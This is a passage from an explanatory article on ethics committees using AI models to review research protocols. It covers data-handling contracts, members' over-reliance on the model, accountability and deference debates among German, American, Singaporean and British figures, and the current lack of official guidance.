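Where public tools are banned, the hospital can run a model on its own computers or sign a contract with a supplier. Resnik and colleagues describe institutions with contracts that give staff access to AI systems protected by encryption and firewalls. The contract should also settle whether the supplier keeps the documents, whether it may train on them and who can read them. The committee should tell applicants about the arrangement on the application form. Past applicants had no such notice, so the committee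 needs to check that it may use their protocols to test the model. It also has to test the installation it will later use, because a good result from a supplier's best model is weak evidence of how a smaller one will perform on the hospital's machines.

### Over-reliance

The figures for the second reader assume that the members keep reading as carefully as before. Suppose they relax because the model will check their work, and miss 8 defective protocols instead of 3. Suppose also that they tire of false alarms and wrongly dismiss half of the model's correct flags. If the model's errors are independent of theirs, it would flag 7.2 of the 8 and the members would act on 3.6. The other 4.4 would get through, which is worse than the 3 they missed without the model.

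Thomas Harter, who chairs the ethics committee at Emplify Health-Gundersen, an American health system, told Kusterbeck that investigators already rely on the committee to catch errors, while the committee relies on investigators to make sure the study is scientifically sound. If a model also reviewed protocols, both could rely on it too.

Members may also find it hard to tell when the model is wrong. In the same article, Joel Seah, a bioethics researcher at the National University of Singapore, contrasts them with doctors, whose medical training helps them question an AI tool's advice. Many committees have no research ethicist or moral philosopher. A lay member who is unsure about a placebo is the most likely to want the model's opinion and perhaps the least able to see what is wrong with it.

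The most useful precaution is probably to make members submit their own list of problems before they can open the model's. They then cannot copy it, and the committee gets a running record of what each side missed. A few times a year, if the members have agreed to such tests in general, staff could also test them with an invented protocol that has a serious defect and a model report that fails to mention it. If the members stop catching these defects, they are relying on the model too much.

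### Who answers for the decision

Germany's medical ethics committees agreed in November 2026 that people would remain responsible for decisions. The committees also plan to write their own guidelines for AI tools and will hold further meetings to do so. Georg Schmidt, who chairs their association, expects AI to change their work substantially in the coming years, Deutsches Ärzteblatt reports.

*Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* takes a similar view. Its first author, Mohammad Hosseini, argues in Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) that ethical review depends on human judgement and accountability, so committees cannot delegate decisions about values to algorithms. Another author, Daniel Eisenman, argues instead that AI is limited in its reasoning and ethical judgement. Eisenman works for Advarra, which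 sells ethics review, though that doesn't necessarily make the argument wrong. Eisenman's reason gets weaker as models improve, but Hosseini's point about accountability would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

Seah, who wrote the Chat-IRB proposal with Porsdam Mann and colleagues, is more open to using AI in the deliberation itself. In an interview about the proposal, Seah describes a model that would take part in full meetings, supply ethical analysis and prompt members to justify departures from earlier decisions. Seah also asks whether a committee with little ethical expertise should defer somewhat to a model that has proved accurate and reliable, and points out that a brief training course is unlikely to make a member an expert in ethical analysis.

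So Seah treats members' lack of expertise as a reason both to worry about over-reliance and to consider deference. These positions are consistent only if someone can show that the model is reliable, and Seah accepts that validated tools for ethics review do not yet exist. A local trial could test how reliably the model finds missing risks and contradictory documents. It is much harder to see how to test its reliability on questions where competent members disagree, such as how many weeks of worse blood sugar control a clearer result justifies. A model could still help with those questions by setting out the arguments on each side without recommending an answer.

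It is unsettled who would be legally responsible if a committee followed a model's bad advice and a participant came to harm. Seah leaves the question to lawyers and legislators, and asks how often anyone has traced harm to a committee's decision. In Britain, the bodies that appoint committee members relieve them of personal liability for their opinions on research ethics, under conditions set out in a statement to each member. Members should ask whether those conditions cover an opinion that draws on a model's report. British committees record referees' advice in their minutes, and members could likewise record what the model flagged and why they accepted or rejected it.

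There is little official guidance on using models in ethics review. In November 2025, Seah told Kusterbeck that no existing guidance specifically addressed the use of generative AI for this purpose. In the United States, Resnik and colleagues have called on federal agencies to write guidance on AI in clinical research for investigators, institutions and committees. The HRA's plan for 2026 to 2028 has three priorities: clarifying when work on AI counts as research, clarifying when AI may search health records for possible participants, and preparing committee members to review studies that involve AI. None covers a committee's use of a model to review a protocol.
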